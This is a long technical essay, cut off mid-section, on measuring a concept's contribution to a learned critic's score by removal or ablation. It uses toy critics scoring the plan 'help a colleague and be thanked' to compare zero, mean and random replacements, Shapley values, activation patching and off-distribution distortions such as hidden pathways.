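# Removing a Concept from a Plan to Measure Its Value: Distortions and Remedies

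## Plans, critics and the removal of a concept

Attribution by removal measures how much one part of an input, or of an internal state, contributes to a learned system's output. An investigator removes the part, runs the system again and measures how much the output changes. Researchers have applied the method to image classifiers, language models and models that predict a diagnosis from a patient's records. When an agent chooses a plan, removal might help explain its motives by showing which feature made the plan attractive. The result depends on what the investigator puts in place of the removed part, and on how the system responds to an altered state that may be unlike anything in its training.

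### An agent that plans

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system learns from rewards, which are numbers that mark outcomes as good or bad. A model-based system also learns a world model, which it uses to predict what will happen around it and choose what to do. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, illustrates this with a man buying a ball. He has a model, since he expects the toy shop to sell balls, and he revises it when he sees one ball land without bouncing. Because he wants a bouncy ball, he buys a different one. If he then drops it on his foot and it hurts, reinforcement learning leads him to think of doing so as a bad idea.

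Many systems of this kind contain a critic, a function trained on past rewards that takes in a state or a plan and returns one number, its estimated value. The world model produces a candidate plan, the critic scores it, and the agent uses the score to decide whether to keep the plan or look for another. Because the critic scores the plan before the agent acts, it can use only the plan's internal representation, which is a pattern of activity spread over many units. A concept is a part of that pattern that stands for one thing, such as "being thanked".

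### Byrnes's account of the brain

Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, holds that the human brain works this way and that engineers may one day build AI that does too. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* says his account divides the whole brain into two interacting systems. The learning subsystem acquires its contents during the animal's lifetime. The steering subsystem, which is mostly fixed by the genome and located in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the innate drives: pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and dozens more.

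Inside the learning subsystem, a thought generator (roughly the cortex) produces thoughts, which for Byrnes include plans, perceptions and memories. Many thought assessors then take the active thought as input. Each assessor learns to predict one signal that the steering subsystem may soon issue. For example, one predicts a sweet taste and another predicts tears. The most important assessor for planning predicts valence, Byrnes's term for the signal of whether a thought is good or bad all things considered. This assessor is the critic in his account.

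Positive valence keeps a thought active and strengthens it, and if the thought includes an immediate movement, the movement tends to follow. Negative valence removes the thought, and the generator produces another, partly at random. Byrnes compares the mechanism to a swimming bacterium that keeps its direction while things go well and otherwise tumbles into a new one. Valence differs from pleasure. Climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater isn't pleasant, but the thought "I'm getting a sweater" has positive valence because it includes the expected warmth.

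That example depends on the fact that valence belongs to a thought about an action, not to the action itself. Going to the gym can appeal to someone who thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, then repel him a second later when he thinks of the noise, the cold and the smell. Any measurement of "what the agent wants" therefore has to begin from one particular representation of the plan.

Concepts acquire value through credit assignment, the process by which learning attaches a reward to whatever the agent was thinking at the time. *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (2023) explains that when a thought has repeatedly had a certain valence, the critic learns to estimate that valence in advance. If opening Twitter has often led directly to seeing a "like", the estimate for opening Twitter moves towards the estimate for the "like", and the same happens when one thought regularly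 leads to another. On this view, the value of a single concept is a learned rule of thumb. If someone likes the moon, their critic raises its estimate for any thought involving the moon, and Byrnes takes the estimate for a whole thought to be roughly a sum of such contributions. Innate drives can override the estimate, as when food arrives in a hungry mouth, so the critic's estimate sometimes differs from the valence that finally acts on the thought.

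Much of this is Byrnes's own hypothesis. He concedes that even the general claim that the brain is a model-based reinforcement learner is somewhat controversial, and he does not think the brain runs any algorithm in the current machine-learning literature. But the division into planner and critic does not depend on his neuroscience, because it applies to any agent that scores its own plans with a learned function.

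### Help a colleague and be thanked

Suppose such an agent forms the plan "help a colleague and be thanked", and the critic scores it highly. The agent might want to help, to be thanked, or both. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) distinguishes two kinds of human reward that correspond to these wants. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to see friends happy and unpleasant to see them suffer. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to be liked, admired and given credit for helping. An agent moved by either reward would carry out the plan, and its behavior wouldn't reveal which one moved it as long as thanks follow help.

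Sympathy and the desire for approval favor different actions in other cases. Sympathy alone can lead a person to look away from suffering, since ignorance removes the discomfort as surely as helping does. Byrnes thinks people resist doing this partly because they want to be seen as compassionate. Sympathy also gives a person some motivation to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against his wishes, which the desire for approval discourages. Someone who knew which concept gave the plan its value could therefore predict what the agent would do when the two motives conflict, for instance when it could help anonymously or accept thanks for someone else's work. A developer who had tried to train an AI system to be helpful would have good reason to find out which concept made the system's plans valuable to it.

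While help and thanks arrive together, watching the agent does little to show which of them it values. Learning also makes the two harder to separate, because in Byrnes's account things that go together tend to acquire similar valence. If a person's mind alternates between the resolution and the cold gym, the resolution becomes less appealing and the cold less unpleasant. An investigator with access to the agent's internals can instead locate the activity that represents "being thanked", remove it from the plan and measure how much the score drops.

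### The formula and its missing term

Write V for the critic and c for the concept under study. The attribution of c, the share of the plan's value that removal credits to it, is

A(c) = V(plan) − V(plan with c replaced).

The second term contains the word "replaced" because a unit in a network always has some activity. To remove a concept, an investigator overwrites its activity with another value, called the replacement value or baseline, and reruns the rest of the computation. This operation is called ablation.

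A toy case shows how much the choice matters. Let h and t be the activities of the concepts "helping a colleague" and "being thanked", each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). An additive critic computes V = 4h + 6t. It was trained on three kinds of thought: half involved neither concept and scored 0, a quarter involved thanks without any help, say for an old favour, and scored 6, and a quarter involved help followed by thanks and scored 10. An interacting critic with the same training computes V = 4h + 6t − 12h(1 − t). The plan "help a colleague and be thanked" has h = 1 and t = 1, and both critics score it at 10.

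| What replaces the activity of "being thanked" | Additive critic: new score | Additive critic: A(t) | Interacting critic: new score | Interacting critic: A(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | −8 | 18 |
| 0.5, its mean over the training thoughts | 7 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1, its value whenever help occurred in training | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

For the additive critic, then, being thanked is worth 6, 3 or 0, and all three figures are correctly calculated. It is worth 6 compared with a plan that has no thanks, 3 compared with one that has an average amount of thanks, and 0 compared with what helping usually brings, which is the plan itself. A(c) has no definite value until the investigator specifies the replacement.

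Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) reached the same conclusion on a larger scale in their research on explaining machine-learning models. *Explaining by Removing* showed that 26 published methods all simulate removing a feature, and that each is defined by three choices: how it removes the feature, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the feature's influence. Some methods replace the feature with zeros or neutral values, some average over many possible values, and others train a separate model without the feature. Covert and colleagues combined these choices to build and compare more than 60 further methods. They trace the idea of removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases alike in every circumstance but one. An ablated plan, however, may differ from the original in more than one circumstance.

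The two critics in the table also show why the training distribution matters, meaning the range of states in a system's training and how often each occurred. Training constrains the critic's output on those states, but only loosely elsewhere. The interacting critic's additional term, −12h(1 − t), equals zero for all three kinds of training thought, so the two critics give identical outputs on them. Their outputs differ only for help without full thanks, a combination that was absent from training and that the first two replacements create.

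### Sharing out the value: the Shapley value

With 0 as the replacement, the interacting critic gives a value of 18 for being thanked and 4 for helping. These add up to 22, but the plan is worth 10. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a total into shares that add up to it. Each concept's share is the average change in score when it is added to the plan, taken over all possible orders of adding the concepts one at a time.

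The two concepts can be added in either order. If helping comes first, it lowers the score from 0 to −8, and being thanked then raises it by 18, to 10. If being thanked comes first, it adds 6 and helping then adds 4. Averaged over the two orders, helping contributes −2 and being thanked contributes 12, which sum to the full score of 10. For the additive critic, the order makes no difference, and the shares are 4 for helping and 6 for being thanked.

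Covert and colleagues argue that game theory favours the Shapley value over other ways of summarising influence. Calculating it still requires a score for every incomplete version of the plan. According to a companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), every method in this family relies on a function that assigns an output to each subset of features, so somebody has to decide what replaces the missing features. The odd result in the example, that helping has negative worth, comes entirely from the −8, the score of a state outside the training distribution.

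### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those from another run of the same network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The investigator runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrites one layer's output with the saved Louvre version, and checks how far the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer shows where the model handles the landmark. Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead show where it handles the language. Setting the same activations to zero would disturb all the information they carry, including both the landmark and the language.

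The direction of the copy also matters. Copying an activation from an altered run into the original one ("noising") tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, while copying from the original run into the altered one ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. For example, if an output requires two components, noising either one breaks the output, but denoising only one does not restore it.

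Heimersheim and Nanda treat ablation with zero or with the mean as patching in a constant instead of activity from a second run. They regard the mean as slightly more principled, since zero activity has no special meaning in a network. For the plan about the colleague, patching would mean having the agent consider "help a colleague who never replies" and copying the activity for thanks from that thought into the thought about the original plan. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested patching on models of up to six billion parameters and found that different metrics and ways of altering the input could lead to different interpretations.

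### Where the evidence comes from

Brain-like AI of the kind Byrnes describes does not yet exist, so nobody can remove a concept from one of its plans. The evidence comes from reward models, language models, game-playing agents, image classifiers and animal brains.

Reward models are the most studied present-day critics. Developers take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that returns a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt to give the answer people preferred a higher score, and use that score as the reward when they train a chatbot. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, stresses that if the reward model learns the wrong preferences, the chatbot inherits them, often in amplified form. The last step in calculating the reward is linear. It is r = w·h + b, where h is here the network's final internal state (a list of 4,096 numbers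 in one model that Nadaf examined), w is a fixed list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The layers that produce h are far from linear. Nadaf's software patches them by swapping activity between the preferred and the rejected answer and measuring the change in r, so the training data already contain the pairs of inputs that patching needs.

Two differences limit the comparison between a reward model and a planning agent's critic. The reward model scores a finished answer, whereas the critic scores a thought about something the agent has yet to do. Developers also usually fix a reward model's weights before they use it, while desires in Byrnes's account keep changing with every reward.

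Some game-playing agents plan with a learned model and a value function, but the value function evaluates positions in a game. Language models and image classifiers usually have no critic, but researchers have tested most removal techniques on them. Animal brains come closest to what Byrnes has in mind, and experimenters remove activity in them by silencing cells.

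## How removal produces a state the critic never saw

In the example above, training included thoughts about thanks without help, so the data fixed the value of thanks alone. Suppose instead that helping (h) and being thanked (t) always occur together in training. Half the thoughts involve neither, (h, t) = (0, 0), and are worth 0. The other half involve both, (1, 1), and are worth 4. Many critics fit these data perfectly, including these two:

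- Critic A: V = 3h + t
- Critic B: V = 2h + 2t − 5(h − t)²

Like the earlier pair, these critics agree on every training thought, because h − t is always 0 in training. An investigator wants to know how much helping adds to the plan "help a colleague and be thanked", which is the state (1, 1), so she sets h to 0 and leaves t at 1.

| State (h, t) | Occurs in training | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
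| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | no | 1 | −3 |
| (1, 0) | no | 3 | −3 |

When helping is removed, the score under critic A falls from 4 to 1, so the measured value of helping is 3. Under critic B the score falls from 4 to −3, so the measured value is 7, which is more than the whole plan's score. If thanks is removed instead, its measured value is 1 under critic A and 7 under critic B.

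Training did not determine the value at (0, 1). Every critic of the form V = ah + (4 − a)t − k(h − t)² fits the data, whatever a and k are. Removal credits helping with a + k, so the data are compatible with any credit. A particular critic's output at (0, 1) depends on its architecture, starting weights and learning algorithm. For example, each training thought changes the two weights of a purely additive critic by the same amount, so a critic that starts with both weights at zero would learn V = 2h + 2t, and removal would credit helping with 2.

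Critic B's figure of 7 combines 2 for the lost help and 5 for the mismatch between thanks and help. Whether the 5 belongs in the answer depends on what the investigator wants to know. If the agent later considers accepting thanks for a colleague's work, and its critic hasn't changed, the score of −3 correctly predicts that it will drop the idea. But the 5 is misleading as an explanation of why the agent liked the original plan, because the mismatch term added nothing to that plan's score.

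### Information lost and information put in

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing a component can change a network's output. Deletion removes information about the input that later computation needed, while spoofing adds wrong information. Spoofing can make the network respond as it would to a different input. It can also produce a response that no training input produced, because the replacement conflicts with the remaining activity and training never shaped the network's response to such a conflict.

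They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, x and x′, and relies on a single component to distinguish them. It gives the two labels probabilities of (1, 0) for x and (0, 1) for x′. If the component's information vanished during a run on x, a sensible output would be (0.5, 0.5). The loss, measured by how far the new probabilities diverge from the old ones, would be log 2, or about 0.69. If the investigator instead replaces the component's activity with its activity from x′, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

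Both kinds of spoofing can occur with the plan about the colleague. Setting both h and t to 0 produces (0, 0), so the critic returns the value of a different, familiar thought. Setting only h to 0 produces the contradictory state (0, 1). In both cases, h = 0 means "no help", which is a definite claim about the plan, rather than "no information about helping".

Li and Janson consider this distinction more precise than asking whether a state is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in training. A neuron's value usually follows almost exactly from the values of others in the same layer, so nearly any edit to a single neuron creates a combination that would almost never occur naturally. Such an edit need not spoof, because the new value may be equivalent to the old one for all later computation. An edit can also spoof while producing a natural state, as (0, 0) does.

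They estimated the size of the effect in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They replaced the output of each of the model's 156 main components in turn with zero, with its mean, or with its activity on a random other sentence. They also searched for the constant that disturbed the model's predictions least. A constant contains no information about the sentence, so it deletes as much as the other replacements do, and any further damage from those replacements must come from spoofing. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as activity from a random sentence.

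By this measure, spoofing accounts for two-thirds to nine-tenths of the effect measured with the usual replacements. The true share could be higher, because even the best constant may cause some spoofing. But the figures come from one small model and one task, and they concern whole components, which are much larger than a single concept.

### Why swapping one coordinate leads outside the natural region

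*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a geometric argument to show why edits so often create unfamiliar states. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, with one state at the right-hand edge, (r, 0), and another at the top, (0, r). If an investigator combines the first state's horizontal coordinate with the second's vertical coordinate, the result is (r, r), which is √2r from the centre and well outside the disc.

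The argument extends to any number of dimensions. If swapping coordinates between natural states never leads outside their region, the region must contain every combination of values that the individual coordinates take in natural states. To build any such combination, we can start with a state that has the right first value, copy in the second value from a state that has it, and continue through the remaining coordinates. Each swap stays in the region, so the final combination is in it too. If the region is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. In a ball, an ellipsoid or a tilted box, some swap therefore leads outside.

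The proof doesn't imply that every swap produces a state outside the disc. Combining two states near the centre gives one that is still inside, but an investigator who tries enough pairs will eventually produce one outside.

The two training thoughts about the colleague, (0, 0) and (1, 1), are opposite corners of a square, and swapping h between them produces the other two corners. Swaps would be safe only if training had also included help without thanks and thanks without help. If we use h + t and h − t as the coordinates instead, the training thoughts become (0, 0) and (2, 0), and swapping either coordinate produces only thoughts that were already in training. But neither coordinate represents helping by itself, so these swaps don't measure the value of helping alone.

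### How far common methods move a state

Grant and colleagues measured divergence, the departure of edited states from natural ones, for three methods that researchers use on language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds to a state the difference between the average activities for two groups of inputs. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 100 contexts and four word positions in each, and averaged the results over all the model's layers.
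- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a state as a combination of a few learned features and then reconstructs the state from them. They compared reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model with 2,000 natural states.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in a network's activity to swap between two runs, so that the output changes as a hypothesis about the network predicts. They used a variant of it on a language model with seven billion parameters and compared the results with 1,000 natural states.

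Their main measure was the Earth Mover's Distance, roughly the least average distance that the points in one set must travel to match the points in another. For all three methods, the distance between edited and natural states exceeded the distance between two sets of natural states. With the autoencoder, the researchers removed nothing, but encoding and reconstructing the state still shifted it. Anyone who then deletes a feature from the reconstruction starts from a state that has already shifted.

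These results show that divergence is common, but Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are invalid. A large displacement can leave the output unchanged.

### When divergence is harmless

The simplest harmless case comes from linear algebra. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and v is a vector for which Wv = 0, then W(x + v) = Wx. These vectors form the null-space of W. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to everything the network computes after the edit. A change v lies in the "behavioral null-space" if adding it to any of the relevant states doesn't change the final output. Suppose the plan's representation included a unit for the color of the colleague's desk, and the critic gave that unit no weight. Ablation could set the unit to a value that never occurred in training, and the score would still be right.

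Divergence can also be harmless along a direction that does affect the output. If later layers respond only to a value's sign, raising it from 2 to 9 makes no difference, even if it has never been that high before.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether an edit is harmful depends on the claim the investigator wants to make. A change in the null-space of W leaves the result of the multiplication unchanged but can alter the individual products that add up to it. Such an edit is safe for a claim about the layer's output but could mislead someone who wants to know which unit produced that output. Similarly, an unnatural route to an answer may not matter to an engineer who only wants to control the output, but it does matter to an investigator who wants to know what made the agent's plan attractive.

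### A silent unit that flips the decision

Grant and colleagues call divergence "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway or sets up a change that appears only later. A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or group of units that is inactive on all natural states but becomes active under an intervention and influences the output. They demonstrate one in a network small enough to check by hand. It takes four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and passes them to three units. Each unit applies a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged:

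- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network adds up the three units, and a positive total means class A. Each class has two natural states. The average class A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average class B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the mean-difference vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to each class B state should turn it into class A.

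| State | Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

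Both patches succeed, but they change the decision through different units. In case 2 the change comes through unit 1, which also responds to a natural class A state. In case 1 it comes entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural states. Unit 3 subtracts x₄, so the patch activates it by setting x₄ to −0.5, below any value that occurs naturally. An investigator who looked only at the totals would miss this difference and conclude that the vector captures how the network recognises class A.

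As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched state to the nearest point among the blends of natural class A states. The decision no longer flips, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural activity caused the flip. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the check also removes the flip in case 2, which went through an ordinary unit. It moves both patched states to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the class A average, which the network scores at 0.

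Critic B can contain a hidden pathway of the same kind. A ReLU network could reproduce its scores at all four corners of the square by adding 2h + 2t to the outputs of two units, ReLU(h − t) and ReLU(t − h), each weighted −5. Both units output 0 on every training thought, so their weights never affect a training score and training never corrects them. When the investigator sets h to 0, ReLU(t − h) becomes active for the first time and lowers the score by 5 points.

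### Changes that appear only in another context

An edit can leave the output as expected on one test and change it on another. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioral change and extend the small network to show how it arises. The larger version chooses among classes A, B and C and has an additional input, v₄, representing context. The score for A is unit 1 plus unit 2 plus half of unit 3, the score for B is always 0.25, and the score for C is unit 3 plus v₄ minus 1.

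In case 1, only unit 3 is active in the patched state. A and B tie at 0.25, which Grant and colleagues count as a decision for A, and C scores v₄ − 0.5. The patch seems to work as intended while v₄ is below 0.75, but above that the network chooses C. In natural states unit 3 is inactive, so C cannot win until v₄ exceeds 1.25. When v₄ is between 0.75 and 1.25, the patched network chooses C even though it would not do so for any natural state in the same context.

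Similarly, removing "being thanked" from a short plan might leave its score unchanged, while removing it from a longer plan that also involves the colleague's manager might lower the score sharply. An investigator who tested only the short plan would record the concept as worthless. Grant and colleagues accept that nobody can test every context. They advise researchers to report units that become active only under the intervention, to move edited states back towards natural ones, and to vary irrelevant details of the context. They also propose a training penalty called the counterfactual latent loss, which keeps edited states close to natural ones.

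### When a search finds the wrong direction

So far the investigator has known which part of the activity represents the concept. In practice she often has to search for it, and searching for the direction with the strongest effect can lead her to a hidden pathway. Two years before Grant and colleagues' paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose one direction in a layer's activity differs between two inputs but is disconnected, meaning it has no influence on later layers. A second direction could influence the output but is dormant, meaning it has the same value for both inputs. Swapping either one alone doesn't change the output, but a search can return the diagonal between them. Swapping along the diagonal moves the activity in both directions by half the difference between the inputs in the disconnected direction,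 and the dormant direction begins to affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a case in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. DAS identified a direction in one layer that appeared to encode the position of the names, although earlier research had found that the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions should be common in language models, but other researchers dispute how often the problem arises in practice.

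A search can also exaggerate a concept's effect without finding a hidden pathway. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared the effects of swapping a learned direction and swapping the whole state that contains it. In one small language model reading a movie review, swapping a direction learned by DAS just before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole state. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output the opposite way. The usual DAS training objective rewards ever larger effects, so it selects such directions. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, making its target the effect of swapping the whole input.

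With critic B, a part also appears to be worth more than the whole, but for a different reason. Removal gives helping and thanks a value of 7 each, and two first-order effects that add up to 4 could not both be 7. The excess comes from the interaction between the concepts, which a first-order calculation leaves out. In both situations, the investigator has reason to doubt the figure when a part appears to be worth more than the whole, even if she knows nothing about the training data.

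It is harder to establish whether hidden pathways distort ordinary experiments, because nobody knows in advance which results in a real network depend on them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The planted pathways were inactive on every test sentence, and switching them off showed which interventions had relied on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". When DAS was trained on the altered models and the planted activity was visible in single units, 81–100% of its successes on this task came mainly through the planted pathways.

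Distance from natural states was a poor guide to which successes were genuine. On the pronoun task, successes that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were, on two common distance measures. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can trigger a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger change. A better test was to hold later units within their ranges from natural runs and measure how much of the decision vanished. This test worked well when individual units had left their ranges, but it was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

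Liu and Chen then applied this test to the original models. With standard patching methods, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in any model and task relied heavily on units outside their natural ranges. The exception was a version of DAS that they had barred from using the most important directions. When they barred only a few directions, about 30% of this version's successes on a grammar task in one model relied heavily on such units.

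The low rate is reassuring about pathways that show up in single units, because the same test detected 80–94% of the successes that used planted pathways of that kind. But it detected at most 2.6% of those that used unnatural combinations of normal values, so such pathways could be common and remain undetected. The rate also comes from interventions that copy or add activity derived from natural runs, and none of them set a concept to zero, as the investigator did with h.

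## Replacing the concept without regard to the rest of the plan

Some researchers accept that removal will create combinations that were absent from the system's training. They think the investigator should break the concept's ties to everything else in the plan, because she wants to learn what the critic itself does with the concept. She picks the replacement value without looking at the other concepts. It may be the same constant for every plan, or a random draw from other thoughts.

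### Setting a concept and observing it

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make the causal argument for this view in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They study models that predict something from a list of features, and rely on Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value.

Critic A's formula is V = 3h + t, and critic B's is V = 2h + 2t − 5(h − t)². In training, both critics gave thoughts with help (h) a score of 4 and thoughts without it a score of 0. Comparing these two groups would suggest that helping is worth 4 to either critic, but the groups also differ in thanks (t), so the difference of 4 reflects the influence of both concepts. If the investigator instead sets h to 1 and then to 0, and lets t take its usual values, 0 half the time and 1 the other half, critic A's average score is 3.5 with help and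 0.5 without it, a difference of 3. Critic B's averages are 0.5 and −1.5, a difference of 2. These differences match the weights in the terms 3h and 2h.

Janzing and colleagues write the average output after someone sets the input X₁ to x₁ as

E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ f(x₁, x₂, x₃) · p(x₂, x₃),

where f is the model and the sum runs over all values of the other two inputs (for continuous inputs it becomes an integral). The probability p(x₂, x₃) does not depend on x₁, because setting X₁ cuts its ties to the other inputs. The tie between X₂ and X₃ survives, since nobody has touched either of them. It follows that an investigator who removes several concepts at once should draw their replacements together, from a single thought.

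An investigator can give the critic a plan with only one of help and thanks, even if such a plan seems to make no sense because help brings thanks in real life. Janzing and colleagues justify this kind of edit by separating an object's true features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. The two normally coincide, but an investigator can change the numbers without changing the object. The only causal fact she needs is that the inputs determine the output, so whether help causes thanks in the world makes no difference to what the critic does with h and t. This argument applies to edits made at the point where the critic receives the plan. An edit made before the world model predicts the consequences of helping is a different intervention, because thanks could then change too.

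### Credit for a concept the critic ignores

The argument is most persuasive when the critic gives a concept no weight. Janzing and colleagues use an example with the same training distribution as ours, in which two features are always both 0 or both 1 and the model returns the first. The corresponding critic is V = 4h, which also fits every training thought. Changing t never changes the critic's score, so independent replacement credits thanks with 0.

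In conditional replacement, the investigator fills each gap with whatever the remaining concepts make likely. If she knows only that the plan includes thanks, she infers that it also includes help and computes a score of 4, up from an average of 2. Thanks therefore adds 2 when she includes it first and nothing when she includes it second. Help and thanks each get a Shapley value of 1, although the critic never uses thanks. With independent replacement, help gets 2 and thanks gets 0.

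Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, had already described this problem as a failure of an axiom they call Dummy, under which a feature that the model does not refer to should receive no credit. They point out that this failure could matter for fairness, because an auditor who uses conditional replacement may conclude that a model relies on a feature its developer deliberately left out. They also trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only three of the ten available features, but conditional replacement also gave credit to the other seven. Replacing each feature with a fixed reference value gave those seven no credit.

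The dispute affected SHAP, a widely used package by Lundberg and Lee that computes Shapley values for model features. SHAP was based in theory on conditional replacement, but the conditional averages were hard to compute, so the package approximated them with independent ones. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was already right and that the improvements made the results worse.

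They tested this on linear models, where they took the correct value of a feature to be its weight multiplied by its distance from its mean. For critic A, this formula gives helping a value of 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5. In simulations with three and ten features, and on smartphone recordings of people's movements, independent replacement came closer to the formula's values than conditional replacement did. However, this is weak evidence for the causal view, because the formula assumes that view. Someone who thinks that thanks deserves credit for signalling help would reject the formula regardless of the results.

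### An axiomatic case for fixed reference values

Sundararajan and Najmi were also responding to a confusion about the Shapley value. Researchers often justify it by a theorem showing that no other way of dividing a total satisfies certain reasonable conditions. But they score incomplete sets of features in different ways, and the theorem gives a separate unique answer for each way of scoring.

Their own proposal, Baseline Shapley, starts from a complete reference input and gives each missing feature its value in that input. They prove that, apart from minor technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies Dummy together with four other axioms:

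- Linearity: the credits for a sum of two models equal the sums of their credits.
- Symmetry: two features that play the same role in the model, and have equal values in both the input and the reference, get equal credit.
- Affine scale invariance: a feature's units and zero point do not affect its credit, so it makes no difference whether a model receives a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.
- Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature never lowers its credit.

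With (0, 0) as the reference, Baseline Shapley gives helping 3 and thanks 1 under critic A, and 2 each under critic B. The shares add up to the plan's score of 4 in both cases, whereas simple removal credited each concept with 7 under critic B. Adding helping first under critic B changes the score by −3, and adding it second changes the score by 7. The mismatch penalty lowers the first change and raises the second by the same amount, so it cancels when the two are averaged. It cancels only because the penalty is the same whichever concept is missing. The interacting critic in the opening section penalised help without thanks but not thanks without help, and there the Shapley value gave helping −2.

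The theorem leaves the choice of reference to the investigator, which Sundararajan and Najmi see as useful flexibility. Someone who has been refused a loan may want an explanation that mentions only things he can change, and he can get one by being compared with a reference applicant of the same age but different education. They concede that the choice takes thought, and when no single reference stands out, as sometimes happens, they suggest averaging over many references drawn at random.

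### Four replacement values

Most work on network internals uses one of four independent replacements. The table shows how much credit helping gets in the plan (1, 1) under each one. For critic B, it also shows how much of that credit comes from the mismatch term.

| Replacement for h | New value of h | Credit under critic A | Credit under critic B | Part of B's credit due to mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
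| Zero | 0 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Random draw | 0 or 1, equally often | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Optimised constant | 0.5 for A, 0.7 for B | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.45 |

The choice of replacement even changes which critic appears to value helping more. It is critic A with the optimised constant and critic B with the other three replacements.

### Zero

With zero as the replacement, the credit is V(1, 1) − V(0, 1). The method needs no data, and for a concept like h, where zero means "absent", the credit is easy to understand as the difference in value between the plan and an otherwise identical plan without help. Researchers still use this method. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, an algorithm replaces the output of each layer in an image-processing network with zeros to decide which layers belong to the circuit, the set of components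 responsible for a behaviour.

The weakness of setting a component to zero is that zero has no special meaning in a network. For this reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which sets components to zero in its main experiments, repeats them using the mean instead.

The credit a concept gets when it is set to zero can depend on how the world model encodes it. Suppose the world model stored helping as u = 2h − 1, so that −1 meant no help and 1 meant help, and the critic adjusted its weights to give every plan the same score as before. Setting u to zero would then mean half-help, and the credit would fall from 3 to 1.5 under critic A and from 7 to 2.25 under critic B, even though the agent's preferences had not changed. Baseline Shapley avoids this problem because its reference value changes with the encoding instead of always being zero.

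### The mean

If the mean replaces the concept, the credit is V(1, 1) − V(h̄, 1), where h̄ is the average of h over a chosen set of thoughts. Unlike zero, the mean changes when the encoding changes. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates this with a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and gender. When the mean is the reference, gender receives the same credit whichever numbers encode the categories.

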